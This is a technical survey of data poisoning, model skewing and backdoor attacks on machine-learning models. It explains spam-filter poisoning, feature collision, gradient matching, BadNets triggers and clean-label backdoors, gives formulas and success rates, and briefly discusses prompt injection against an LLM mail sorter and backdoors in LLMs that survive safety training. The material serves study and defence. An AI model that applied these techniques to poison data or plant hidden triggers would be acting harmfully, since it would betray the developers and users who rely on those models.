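# Data poisoning and model skewing in machine learning, and how the OWASP lists classify them

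## What data poisoning is and where it enters a training pipeline

Data poisoning is deliberately adding, changing or removing training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves. For example, an attacker can poison a spam filter by getting the right emails into its training data, without breaking into the filter itself. Model skewing is a similar attack on systems already in use. Many services keep retraining their models on what users send and click, so an attacker who distorts the mix of that feedback can make the model's decisions drift. Model poisoning directly changes the model's files or parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of its data.

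The first known data poisoning attack dates to 2006 and targeted software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation started in 2001 whose volunteers produce free guidance on software security. It is best known for its Top 10 lists, which each cover the main risks in one kind of software and help developers decide what to fix first. Two of these lists cover poisoning. The Machine Learning Security Top 10, which OWASP still labels a draft, has three entries on it: ML02:2023 (Data Poisoning Attack), ML08:2023 (Model Skewing) and ML10:2023 (Model Poisoning). The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers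 software built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. Its 2026 edition, released in August (OWASP, 2026), combines data and model poisoning in one entry, LLM05:2026. Each code gives the list, the entry's place in it and the year.

### Why control of examples gives control of behaviour

Take an email provider that wants a spam filter. It gathers n old emails, each with a label, spam or legitimate. The filter is a function with adjustable parameters θ that takes an email x and returns a probability that the email is spam. A loss function ℓ then scores each answer against the label y: close to zero if the filter gave the correct label a high probability, large if it gave it a low one. Training is a search for the parameters that make the average loss small:

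L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Now suppose an attacker supplied m of the n emails, and write p for the share m/n. The average splits into two parts:

L(θ) = (1 − p) · L_clean(θ) + p · L_poison(θ)

The attacker wrote the emails in the second part. The formula doesn't include who supplied an email or why, so training fits both parts at once and finds parameters that make the combined loss low. The clean emails still push the parameters the other way, so the attacker influences the model but rarely controls it fully.

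A small share of poisoned data can have a large effect, as a toy example with invented numbers shows. A very crude spam filter looks only at whether an email contains the word "invoice". In its training set of 1,000 emails, 50 contain the word, of which 40 are legitimate and 10 are spam. Under the standard loss for probabilities (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label), the loss over those 50 emails is smallest when the filter gives them a spam probability of 10/50, or 20%. The attacker then sends 60 spam messages containing the word, and the provider adds them to the training set, labelled as spam. The loss is now smallest at 70/110, about 64%, and the filter starts blocking genuine invoices. The attacker supplied less than 6% of the training set but more than half of the emails containing "invoice".

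The 2008 attack on spam filters worked similarly. Vassilev and colleagues describe how the attackers wrote spam containing long runs of words that are common in legitimate mail, and the filter's false positives went up. A real filter weighs many words together, so shifting one of them has less effect than in the toy case, and the long runs of words make up for that. Nobody had to mislabel anything, because the 60 messages really were spam. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example carries a label that a human reviewer would accept, so checking the labels again will not find the attack.

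### Who can tamper, stage by stage

The training pipeline runs from data collection to deployment and continues through any later tuning and retraining. Different people can access the data at different stages.

**Collection.** The provider trains on email, which anyone can send, so strangers write some of the training data. The provider may also buy or download a ready-made set of examples, which the supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, could have altered before delivery.

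**Labelling.** Labels may come from staff, contractors, automatic rules or customers who press a "report spam" button. Any of these sources can supply wrong labels, and the button is the easiest to abuse because an attacker can open accounts. Often the attacker controls the examples but not the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give malware detection as a realistic example. Attackers can submit files to a shared threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine the labels.

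**Storage.** An intruder, or an insider who already has access, can change records in the database or on their way to it. *Development-time threats*, a chapter of OWASP's AI Exchange guide, explains that programmers usually test on fake data, whereas a model has to train on real data, so the development environment contains sensitive and valuable data. Third-party data-processing libraries run there too, and a malicious one could alter the training set.

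**Pretraining.** The provider might build its filter on a large language model. Pretraining is the model's first training, on a very large collection of text, much of it from the public web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. No team can read that much, and anyone who publishes on the web may end up contributing to the collection. The email provider normally has no part in this stage and cannot see the data.

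**Tuning.** After pretraining, developers adjust the model with much smaller datasets, such as example answers and human judgements about which of two answers is better. This post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The provider may then tune it again on its own labelled emails. Developers often recruit many people to write and rate the examples, and any of them could be an attacker. Because the datasets are small, one contributor's share can be far larger than any web page's share of the pretraining text.

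**Retraining on feedback.** Spam changes, so the provider retrains on recent mail and recent reports. When a customer presses "not spam", that report becomes training data, and an attacker can be a customer. Model skewing happens at this stage, and the documented incidents are concentrated here too. Vassilev and colleagues list three, all involving systems that updated themselves on data from the public: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and Gmail's spam filter. In several campaigns around the same time as the Tay incident, attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's filter so that later malicious mail would pass.

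The provider may **download someone else's trained model** instead of training one from scratch. Whoever trained it could have poisoned the data or edited the parameters, and the provider inherits the result without seeing the data. Tuning the model on clean emails does not reliably remove the tampering. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which hidden behaviour survived both later fine-tuning and extra safety training. OWASP notes that the recipient cannot protect the parameters while someone is altering them, which leaves only later checks and countermeasures.

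Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, and the short list of three incidents is consistent with that. But they also cite work showing that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of public web datasets, and Gmail's attackers needed only email. The difficulty depends heavily on the stage, since an attacker must break in to rewrite the provider's database but needs only an account to send the provider messages.

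### Describing an attacker

Security researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and published results on poisoning make little sense without all of these.

Poisoning attacks differ in their goals. In an availability attack, the attacker wants the model to get worse on ordinary inputs, for instance by making the spam filter block so much real mail that customers switch it off. OWASP's AI Exchange calls this sabotage. In a targeted attack, the filter behaves normally except on particular inputs, such as a planned phishing message, which it lets through. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word or condition the attacker chose. A filter with a backdoor lets through any spam that contains the trigger.

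A backdoor asks more of the attacker than a targeted attack does, because the attacker has to reach the training data first and then, later, the inputs, to place the trigger in them. For someone attacking an image classifier inside a factory the second step could be the hard part. For a spammer it costs nothing, since spammers write the inputs anyway. (OWASP's AI Exchange uses "targeted" for backdoors as well, so its categories and those of Vassilev and colleagues do not line up exactly.)

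Some poisoning attacks are also easier to notice than others, depending on their goal. Routine monitoring can detect a broad fall in accuracy. A backdoor is harder to notice because it leaves ordinary results intact, testers mostly try normal cases, and reading through the model's parameters doesn't reveal it.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings, to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries and see the answers. Gray-box covers the wide range in between. For example, a gray-box attacker might know what type of model the provider uses and have similar emails, train a substitute filter, and design poison that works on it, hoping it also works on the provider's filter. The 2008 spam attack was white-box. Researchers study white-box attacks because they show the worst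 a defender could face, so a successful one is evidence that a weakness exists but much weaker evidence that an outsider could exploit it.

An attacker's capability is the access they have to the system. They may have access to the training examples, their labels, the inputs to the deployed model, the model's parameters, or the source code of the training software, or they may only be able to query the model. An ordinary spammer can write training examples and later inputs, and can query the filter by sending mail to their own account and checking which folder it lands in. The spammer can also partly control the labels through the reporting button, but has no access to the code or the parameters.

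### Poisoning rate, attack success rate and clean accuracy

The poisoning rate, p in the formula above, is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. It is different from the absolute number of poisoned examples. A rate of 0.1% means ten emails in a training set of ten thousand, but ten thousand emails in a set of ten million. The spammer in the toy case reached a rate of 5.7% with 60 messages, which would be 0.0006% of a set of ten million. Only experiments can settle whether the rate or the absolute number better predicts success.

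The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. If the spammer sends 200 messages with the trigger and 190 reach the inbox, the rate is 95%. To show the effect of the poisoning, this rate has to be compared with the rate for an unpoisoned filter. If an unpoisoned filter would have let 8 of the 200 through, the poisoning raised the rate from 4% to 95%, a much larger effect than if the unpoisoned filter would have let 150 through.

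Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary, unattacked inputs. Availability attacks aim to lower it, but targeted and backdoor attackers want it to stay the same so that nobody investigates, which makes it a poor way to detect them. If one company's mail makes up 0.1% of all traffic and the poisoned filter misclassifies every one of that company's messages, overall accuracy drops by at most 0.1 percentage points. The measurement can also be unreliable, because if the provider takes its test set from collected emails that include the attacker's, the test set contains poison too.

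### Attacks and accidents that resemble poisoning

Evasion alters the input without changing the model's parameters. For example, a spammer might misspell a telltale word to get a message past a trained filter. If the message gets through, nobody reports it, and the provider later adds it to the training set as legitimate mail, the next version of the filter learns from it. This is also poisoning if the spammer intended it.

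Prompt injection is specific to systems built on language models. Suppose the provider sorts mail with an LLM, and an email contains text that the model treats as an instruction to mark the message safe. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to such models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. The injected text works only while it is part of the model's input, so the model handles the next message normally once the email is deleted. A poisoned filter, however, stays poisoned until someone retrains or replaces it.

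The boundary is less clear for systems that look up documents and add them to the model's input before it answers. OWASP's AI Exchange counts tampering with those documents as data poisoning, on the grounds that they steer the model's behaviour just as training data does, and it recommends the same protections for both. The narrower definition of data poisoning covers only data that a model trains on, so it excludes such tampering.

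Bad data can also get in by accident. A training set scraped from the web contains false statements that their writers sincerely believed, and a model that repeats them does the same harm as one that repeats planted lies. OWASP's AI Exchange treats planted data as sabotage and accidental errors as outside the scope of security. Unlike honest mistakes, attackers adapt to the checks. An attacker who learns that the provider throws out odd-looking emails will write ordinary-looking ones, so OWASP considers standard data-quality checks helpful but insufficient. Accidental and planted data can be hard to tell apart in a live system. A sudden run of "not spam" reports on a bulk mailing may come from the sender's fake accounts or from customers who wanted the newsletter.

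## How poisoned examples change what a classifier learns

A simple spam filter might classify messages by a single spam score. Its provider trains it on ten legitimate messages that average 2 and ten spam messages that average 8. Training consists of computing the two averages and setting the cutoff halfway between them, at 5. Anything above the cutoff goes to the spam folder, so the filter blocks a spam message that scores 6.

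An attacker who wants that message delivered adds k messages that score 10 and carry the label "legitimate". The legitimate average becomes

(10 · 2 + k · 10) / (10 + k)

With three added messages, the average is 50/13, or 3.85, and the cut moves to 5.92, so the filter still blocks the message. With four, the average is 60/14, or 4.29, the cut moves to 6.14, and the message gets through. The attacker didn't change the spam examples or the training rule.

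Four poisoned messages out of 24 is a poisoning rate of 17%, which is high. The attacker needs that many only because the score stops at 10. On a scale with no upper limit, one message scoring 25 and labeled "legitimate" would move the cut to 6.05. Research on poisoning therefore limits how extreme a poisoned example may be, and the results depend heavily on that limit. The attack could also be clean-label, since a real newsletter full of sales talk might score 10.

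### Why the best poison is hard to compute

The attacker chooses the poison first and the provider trains afterwards, so the attacker has to plan around the result of someone else's training. Researchers write this as a problem with two levels:

choose D_p to maximise A(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D_c ∪ D_p, θ)

D_c is the clean data, D_p the poison, L the training loss and A the attacker's objective. In an availability attack, A is the model's loss on clean data. In a targeted attack, A is high when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer on one particular input. Both levels are easy to solve for the midpoint filter. Training has a simple formula because an average is the number with the smallest total squared distance to its examples. The attacker's best move is to put every poisoned message at 10.

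Logistic regression is the next step up. It multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. If training also penalises large weights, exactly one set of weights β is best, and it satisfies

Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) · xᵢ + 2λβ = 0

where the sum runs over clean and poisoned examples alike, pᵢ is the predicted probability, yᵢ the label (0 or 1), xᵢ the features and λ the strength of the penalty. An example pulls on the weights in proportion to how wrong the model is about it and how large its features are. The attacker can put this equation in place of "the provider trains the model" and search over poison and weights together.

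In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) poisoned classifiers trained on eight datasets. Their attacker added examples equal in number to 5–20% of the clean training set, half with each label, and chose only their features. At 5%, average accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on a public spam dataset but by 1.4 points on a breast-cancer one. The largest drop on any dataset was 29 points, for detecting forged banknotes. Computing an attack took under a second, except on the spam data, where it took 8 to 68 seconds.

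Accuracy also understated the damage. On a dataset of US colleges where 73% of examples belong to one class, a model can score 73% by always predicting that class. Costa and colleagues therefore also reported the correlation between predictions and true classes, which is zero when the predictions carry no information. It fell close to zero once the poison reached 15% on the college data and 10% on the spam data.

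The attacker here knows the whole training set, and the poisoned points could take feature values that no real email has. These attacks are also only the best that a quick search found. Costa and colleagues gave a second solver an hour per case to prove how much damage the worst possible attack could do. Their new formulation gave much tighter upper limits than the standard one, but proving that a given attack was the worst remained difficult. If that is hard for logistic regression, a model that survives the known attacks may still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

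The equation trick fails for deep networks because training doesn't lead to one best set of parameters. The result depends on the random starting point and the order of the data. The attacker also needs to know how changing a pixel in a poisoned image would change the finished model. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) explains that an exact answer requires tracing the effect back through every training step, which is intractable. MetaPoison, an earlier attack, traced it through only a couple of steps at a time, and *Witches' Brew* estimates that this took as much computation as about 8,900 epochs (passes through the training data) of ordinary training. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives the same computational burden as the reason heuristic attacks became appealing.

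Researchers are still finding better approximations, but for small models. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses availability poisoning as one of its test problems, and the largest classifier it attacks has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer.

### The first attacks: spam filters and support vector machines

The 2008 spam attack mentioned earlier targeted SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives every word w a score between 0 and 1:

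P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are how many of each contain the word w. After smoothing the word scores, the filter combines those of the most informative words into one score for the message and uses it to classify the message as legitimate, unsure or spam.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a word appears in ten legitimate messages and no spam. Its raw score is 0. If 101 attack messages containing the word arrive and the provider trains on them as spam, the score rises to 0.91. A more common word, found in 100 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages, goes from 0.05 to 0.51.

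Nelson, Barreno and colleagues point out in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that the best attack message contains every possible word, because adding a word doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. They approximated this message with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most frequent words from posts on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and the filter always trained on the attack mail as spam.

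The test used a 10,000-message training set, half of it spam, from a public corpus based on emails from the energy company Enron. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. However, the attack messages were much longer than normal mail. A set of 204 contained 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the clean mail combined, so a provider checking message sizes would have noticed. Although the attack counts as white-box, the dictionary version requires little knowledge beyond the victim's language.

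Nelson and colleagues also tested an attack on one specific future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses words that the bid will contain and sends spam full of them. With 300 attack messages and correct guesses for 30% of the words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the 20 target messages. Partial guesses work because the spam scores of words in the attack rise a lot, while those of the words left out fall only a little.

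Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a model where the best poison isn't obvious. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap, tolerating some examples on the wrong side. Only the examples on the edge of the gap or past it affect the boundary. The attack starts by copying an example from one class and giving it the other class's label. The attacker then:

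1. trains the model with the extra example included;
2. computes which small change to the example would most increase the model's loss on a separate validation set;
3. makes that change, and repeats until the loss stops rising.

Step 2 has an exact formula because the model's solution shifts smoothly as the example moves, as long as the same examples stay on the edge of the gap and the same ones stay past it. The search can still get stuck at a point that is better than those around it but not the best overall.

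"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" tests the attack on pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0) from MNIST, a standard image collection, with 100 training images each time. In the runs shown, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search starts from an ordinary mislabelled image, so its first step shows the effect of a random label flip. The finished attack did much more damage. During the search, a 7 labelled "1" gradually straightened until it resembled a 1.

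One poisoned image in about 100 is again a rate of 1%, but the training set is tiny, and the results varied a lot between runs. Biggio and colleagues also let the attacker see the training data, which they call generally unrealistic. They suggest a real attacker could collect similar data instead.

### Flipping labels at random

The simplest availability attack is label flipping, where the attacker changes some of the labels but leaves the examples alone. It needs no knowledge of the model. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) studied the crudest version, giving random wrong labels to randomly chosen images in a training set of 8,000 from MNIST. They then tested three models on 2,000 clean images. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

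| Accuracy on clean MNIST images | No poison | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 94.0% |

Flipping one label in five lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 7 points and the random forest's by less than 1. The forest's small rise between 5% and 10% flipped labels is only four images out of 2,000, too few to be meaningful. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures, the pattern was similar, except that the support vector machine lost the most accuracy.

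Khan and Abusaqer didn't test why the random forest stayed accurate. A likely reason is that random flips spread the wrong labels across the other nine digits. When 20% of the 3s are mislabeled, each wrong digit gets only about 2% of them, so a large majority of the votes the forest averages are still for 3. An attacker who changed all of those labels to the same wrong digit would probably do more damage. The NIST taxonomy also notes that an availability attack by label flipping may need a large share of the data.

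Flipping is much more efficient for a targeted attack. An attacker who controls labels can insert a few copies of the target input with the wrong label, and a flexible model will memorise them. Most work on targeted poisoning assumes a clean-label attack instead, because flipping is too easy to be of much research interest and human labellers would often catch it.

### Feature collision

In a neural network that classifies images, most of the layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer draws straight boundaries between classes in the space of those numbers. Two images can look completely different to a person and still have nearly the same features.

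Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this gap. The attacker picks a target image t, say a particular photo of a fish, and a base image b from the class the attacker wants the model to answer with, say a dog. The poisoned image p is the x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the features of x. The left part pulls the features towards the fish and the right part keeps the pixels close to the dog, with β here setting the balance between them. A human labeller sees a dog and correctly labels it "dog". During training, the last layer has to move its boundary to put this point on the dog side, and the fish, which sits almost at the same place, goes with it. The attacker never alters the fish photo.

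They first tested the attack on transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network somebody else has trained, freezes its feature layers and trains only the last layer on new data. The task was telling dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. In all 1,099 trials, each with a different target image, one poisoned image was enough to make the network misclassify its target. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

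The paper explains why a 100% success rate from one poisoned image in 1,801 is unusually high. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example, including the poisoned one. Fitting the poisoned example turned the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average.

When the developer trains all the layers, a single poisoned image fails. The feature layers adjust until the poisoned dog image has dog features again, while the target's features stay in their original class. Shafahi and colleagues instead blended a faint copy of the target, at 20–30% opacity, into about 50 poisoned images made from different base images. The network couldn't easily separate the target from all of them, so the target's features moved into the wrong class. On a small network, this made the classifier label a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The attack worked 53% of the time on randomly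 chosen aeroplanes and 70% on aeroplanes that the clean model was already unsure about.

Feature collision also requires the attacker to know f. A poisoned image that collides with the target in one network's features may be nowhere near it in another's. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), Zhu and colleagues address this with the convex polytope attack, which crafts several poisoned images against several networks at once so that the target's features are a weighted average of the poisoned images' features. If a straight boundary puts all the poisoned images on the dog side, the target is on the dog side too, because it lies between them.

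### Gradient matching

Networks learn by gradient descent, in which each training step adjusts the parameters in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss on the current examples. If the attacker could add the target image to the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would push the model towards the wrong answer. A clean-label attack can use only correctly labelled images, so Geiping and colleagues altered such images to give the model nearly the same push.

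They start from a network already trained on clean data and compute two gradients. One, g_t, is the gradient from the target with the attacker's label. The other, g_p, is the sum of the gradients from the poisoned images with their own correct labels. They then adjust the pixels of the poisoned images, within a small limit, to minimise

1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

which is zero when the two point in exactly the same direction. A developer who trains on these images reduces the ordinary loss and, without knowing it, also the attacker's.

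The paper proves that the attack works if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough. However, the attacker can only align them for one fixed set of parameters, so the proof doesn't guarantee success on a freshly initialised network. In the paper's experiments, the alignment stayed positive for the whole run when a network was trained on poisoned data, but turned negative when it was trained on clean data.

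The main tests used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photos in ten classes, the attack succeeded 90% of the time when the attacker altered 1% of the images by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel. In the same test, a version of feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time and MetaPoison 42.5%. These rates come from only ten targets, each tried on eight newly trained networks. On ImageNet, which has over a million images, altering 0.05% of them by at most 8 levels succeeded 80% of the time. Making the ImageNet poison took under four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison.

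Geiping and colleagues also uploaded poisoned ImageNet data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without showing the customer its design. For the one target they tried, the attacker's label was among the model's top five guesses in all five runs but was its first guess in only one. They altered 0.1% of the data and allowed pixel changes of up to 32 levels, four times the limit used for the 80% result.

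### What happens when the victim trains differently

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues suspected that the published success rates of poisoning attacks depended on convenient test conditions. They rebuilt the original experiments, ran 100 trials of each with randomly chosen targets, and changed one condition at a time.

The attacks proved fragile. In the original setups, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and the convex polytope attack 88%. When the victim used a standard optimiser and data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping training images, which nearly everyone does), the rates fell to 51% and 19%. When the victim's network had a different design from the attacker's, both rates fell below 20%. Flipping the target photo left to right cut feature collision's success rate to 7%. This matters to anyone trying to hide a physical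 object, because photos of the same object vary. Some of the "clean" images also had distortions that a reviewer would easily notice.

They also questioned how papers state an attacker's budget. When they held the poisoning rate at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, success rates varied with no consistent trend, and two attacks swapped places in the ranking. A result at 1% of one dataset is therefore a poor guide to results at 1% of another.

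To compare attacks fairly, a benchmark lets each pixel change by at most 8 brightness levels and uses standard training and fixed random targets. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10. Bullseye polytope refines the convex polytope attack by placing the target in the middle of the poisoned images in feature space.

| Attack | Rebuilt original setup | Transfer learning, known network | Transfer learning, unknown networks | All layers trained from scratch |
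|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | not tested | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | not tested | 26% |

Every transfer-learning attack tested failed at least nine times in ten when the attacker didn't know the network. Gradient matching did much better than the other attacks against networks trained from scratch, but it succeeded only 26% of the time. Its original paper reported 90%, with a limit on pixel changes that was twice as large and a victim that used the same network design as the attacker.

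The results in *Witches' Brew* support the objection and partly answer it. Poison made without regard to augmentation worked every time on a victim that didn't augment its training data and 32.5% of the time on one that did. Including random crops and flips while making the poison raised success against an augmenting victim to 91%. On Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, poison made with ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18 and 8% on VGG11, an older design. Making it with six networks of three designs raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%. So an attacker who can list the victim's likely choices can prepare for them with extra work.

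Average success rates can hide large differences between individual poisoning attacks. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025, revised September 2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues used gradient matching on 100 photos of planes from CIFAR-10, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate at a 1% budget was 79%, but 59% of the cases succeeded in all eight repeats and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

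The difference depends partly on how hard the target is for a clean network to classify. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly during training. For planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 images that the clean networks classified correctly most often, and 94% of the time on the 50 they classified correctly least often. A smaller budget weakens the attack everywhere. For dogs, which are easy to poison, cutting the budget from 1% to 0.1% lowered success from 96% to 26% on the consistently classified images and from 99% to 66% on the inconsistent ones.

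Some of the easy successes needed no poison, because the clean model already gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted in 1,135 of 9,000 pairings of a target image with a wrong class. The comparison between wrong classes excludes these pairings.

Their measure is better at picking out extremes than at ranking ordinary images. Across 200 randomly chosen targets, its correlation with gradient matching's success was only −0.14. It also didn't predict success consistently on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, and the authors attribute that failure to underfitting.

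Xu and colleagues tested only white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. For attackers who know less, they cite the 2020 benchmark, where attack performance dropped severely. Even with full knowledge, attacks on VGG-13, another older design, succeeded only 9% of the time for one wrong class and 22% for another when they targeted the images it classified most reliably.

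## Backdoors planted through data or written into the model's weights

Feature collision and gradient matching change a model's answer on one input, which the attacker has to pick before training. With a backdoor, the attacker can add a trigger to any input after training and get the planned answer. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or, without access to that data, by changing the model's parameters directly.

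### How a model learns a trigger

Suppose the spam filter is a logistic regression, and one of its features, t, is 1 when an email contains a certain odd string of characters and 0 when it doesn't. The filter's score is

s = w · x + v · t

where x holds the ordinary word features, w their weights and v the weight on the odd string. The higher the score, the higher the spam probability p. No genuine email contains the string, so t is 0 throughout the clean data and the second term disappears whatever value v has. The loss on clean emails doesn't depend on v at all.

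The attacker now adds spam emails that contain the string and carry the label "legitimate". Each example contributes (p − y) · t, the filter's error times the feature, to the gradient for v, the string's weight. Since t is 0 for emails without the string, only the poisoned emails change v, and they all lower it. If typical spam scores 4, a spam probability of 98%, training can lower v to −9. Spam with the string then scores −5, a probability of 0.7%, while v has no effect on other emails. Clean accuracy can still drop slightly, because the poisoned emails also change the weights of ordinary words until v is negative enough to offset the spam words in those emails. A common word would make a poor trigger because unpoisoned emails that contain it would push v back up.

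A neural network that reads raw pixels has no ready-made feature t and has to build one during training. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that networks do build one. The attacker in the paper is a company that trains a network for a customer. The customer fixes the network's design, tests the finished network on held-out data and rejects it if the accuracy is too low. If the company could change the design, it could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. Because it can't, the customer's network has to both perform its normal task and respond to the trigger.

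The first test used the handwritten digits of MNIST and a network that normally gets 99.5% of them right. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner that is dark in every clean image. Gu and colleagues added copies of training images with the trigger and a wrong label, then retrained the network. They tried all 90 ways of getting one digit classified as another. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the normally trained network, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images failed to get the attacker's label. In a harder version, every triggered digit had to be classified as the next digit up. That worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and the error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the normally trained network. Some filters in the backdoored network's first layer had specialised in detecting the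 trigger.

The second test used a detector for US traffic signs. The trigger was a picture the size of a sticky note, and the attacker wanted the detector to classify stop signs with that picture on them as speed-limit signs.

| Accuracy or success rate | Honest detector | Yellow square | Bomb picture | Flower picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over clean signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
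| Clean speed-limit signs only | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Stop signs with trigger read as speed limits | not reported | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues call the clean accuracy comparable, which is true on average, but the bomb version lost 12 points on speed-limit signs. A customer could find that drop by comparing results class by class with an honestly trained detector, but anyone able to train one would have little reason to hire the company. The team also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence, though this was a test of only one sign.

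The sticker itself causes some of the errors, because the accuracy of the detector without a backdoor fell from 90% to 82% on signs that carried one. A third kind of detector, trained to give random wrong answers whenever the yellow square appeared, was 1.3% accurate on signs with that square.

### Why an ordinary test set misses it

An ordinary test set contains almost no inputs with the trigger. If a trigger appears by chance in one ordinary image in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 images has about a one-in-ten chance of containing it. If it does, the backdoor adds one mistake to the roughly 1,000 that a model with 90% accuracy would make anyway.

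The attack success rate would expose the backdoor, but a tester cannot measure that rate without the trigger. Trying every possible trigger works only for very simple ones. A tester could light up each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image in turn, but there are over two trillion ways to choose five of them. Detection methods therefore look for side effects in the data or the network.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives further training. They took a US sign detector with a backdoor and adapted it to Swedish signs using only clean Swedish images. It scored 74.9% on clean signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a detector adapted from a network without a backdoor. With the trigger present, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the other detector. The backdoor survived but was weaker. The test was also mild, because the adaptation retrained only the last layers and left unchanged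 the convolutional layers, which contain the neurons that respond to the trigger.

Gu and colleagues then found those neurons and multiplied their input weights by 20. Accuracy fell to 45.1% on inputs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean inputs. The 25% drop in the abstract of *BadNets* comes from this strengthened version, in which the attacker edited the weights by hand.

### Backdoors with correct labels

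Mislabelled images are the weak point of the BadNets recipe, since a stop sign labelled "speed limit" looks wrong to anyone who checks. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, measured how easily a defender could find such images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted photos, then used it to rank a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 photos, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted. About 20 of the 100 poisoned photos were among the 300 worst fits, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also describes mislabelled poison as often the easiest kind to filter out.

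Turner and colleagues found that the obvious fix fails when the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the chosen class, such as photos of birds if triggered images should be classified as "bird". Even with the trigger on a quarter of the class's training photos, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

In the toy filter, spam labelled "legitimate" starts with an error of 0.98. A genuine email that scores −4 has an error of 0.02, so it changes v about 55 times less. The model already classifies that email correctly without the trigger, so training on it does little to teach the model the trigger.

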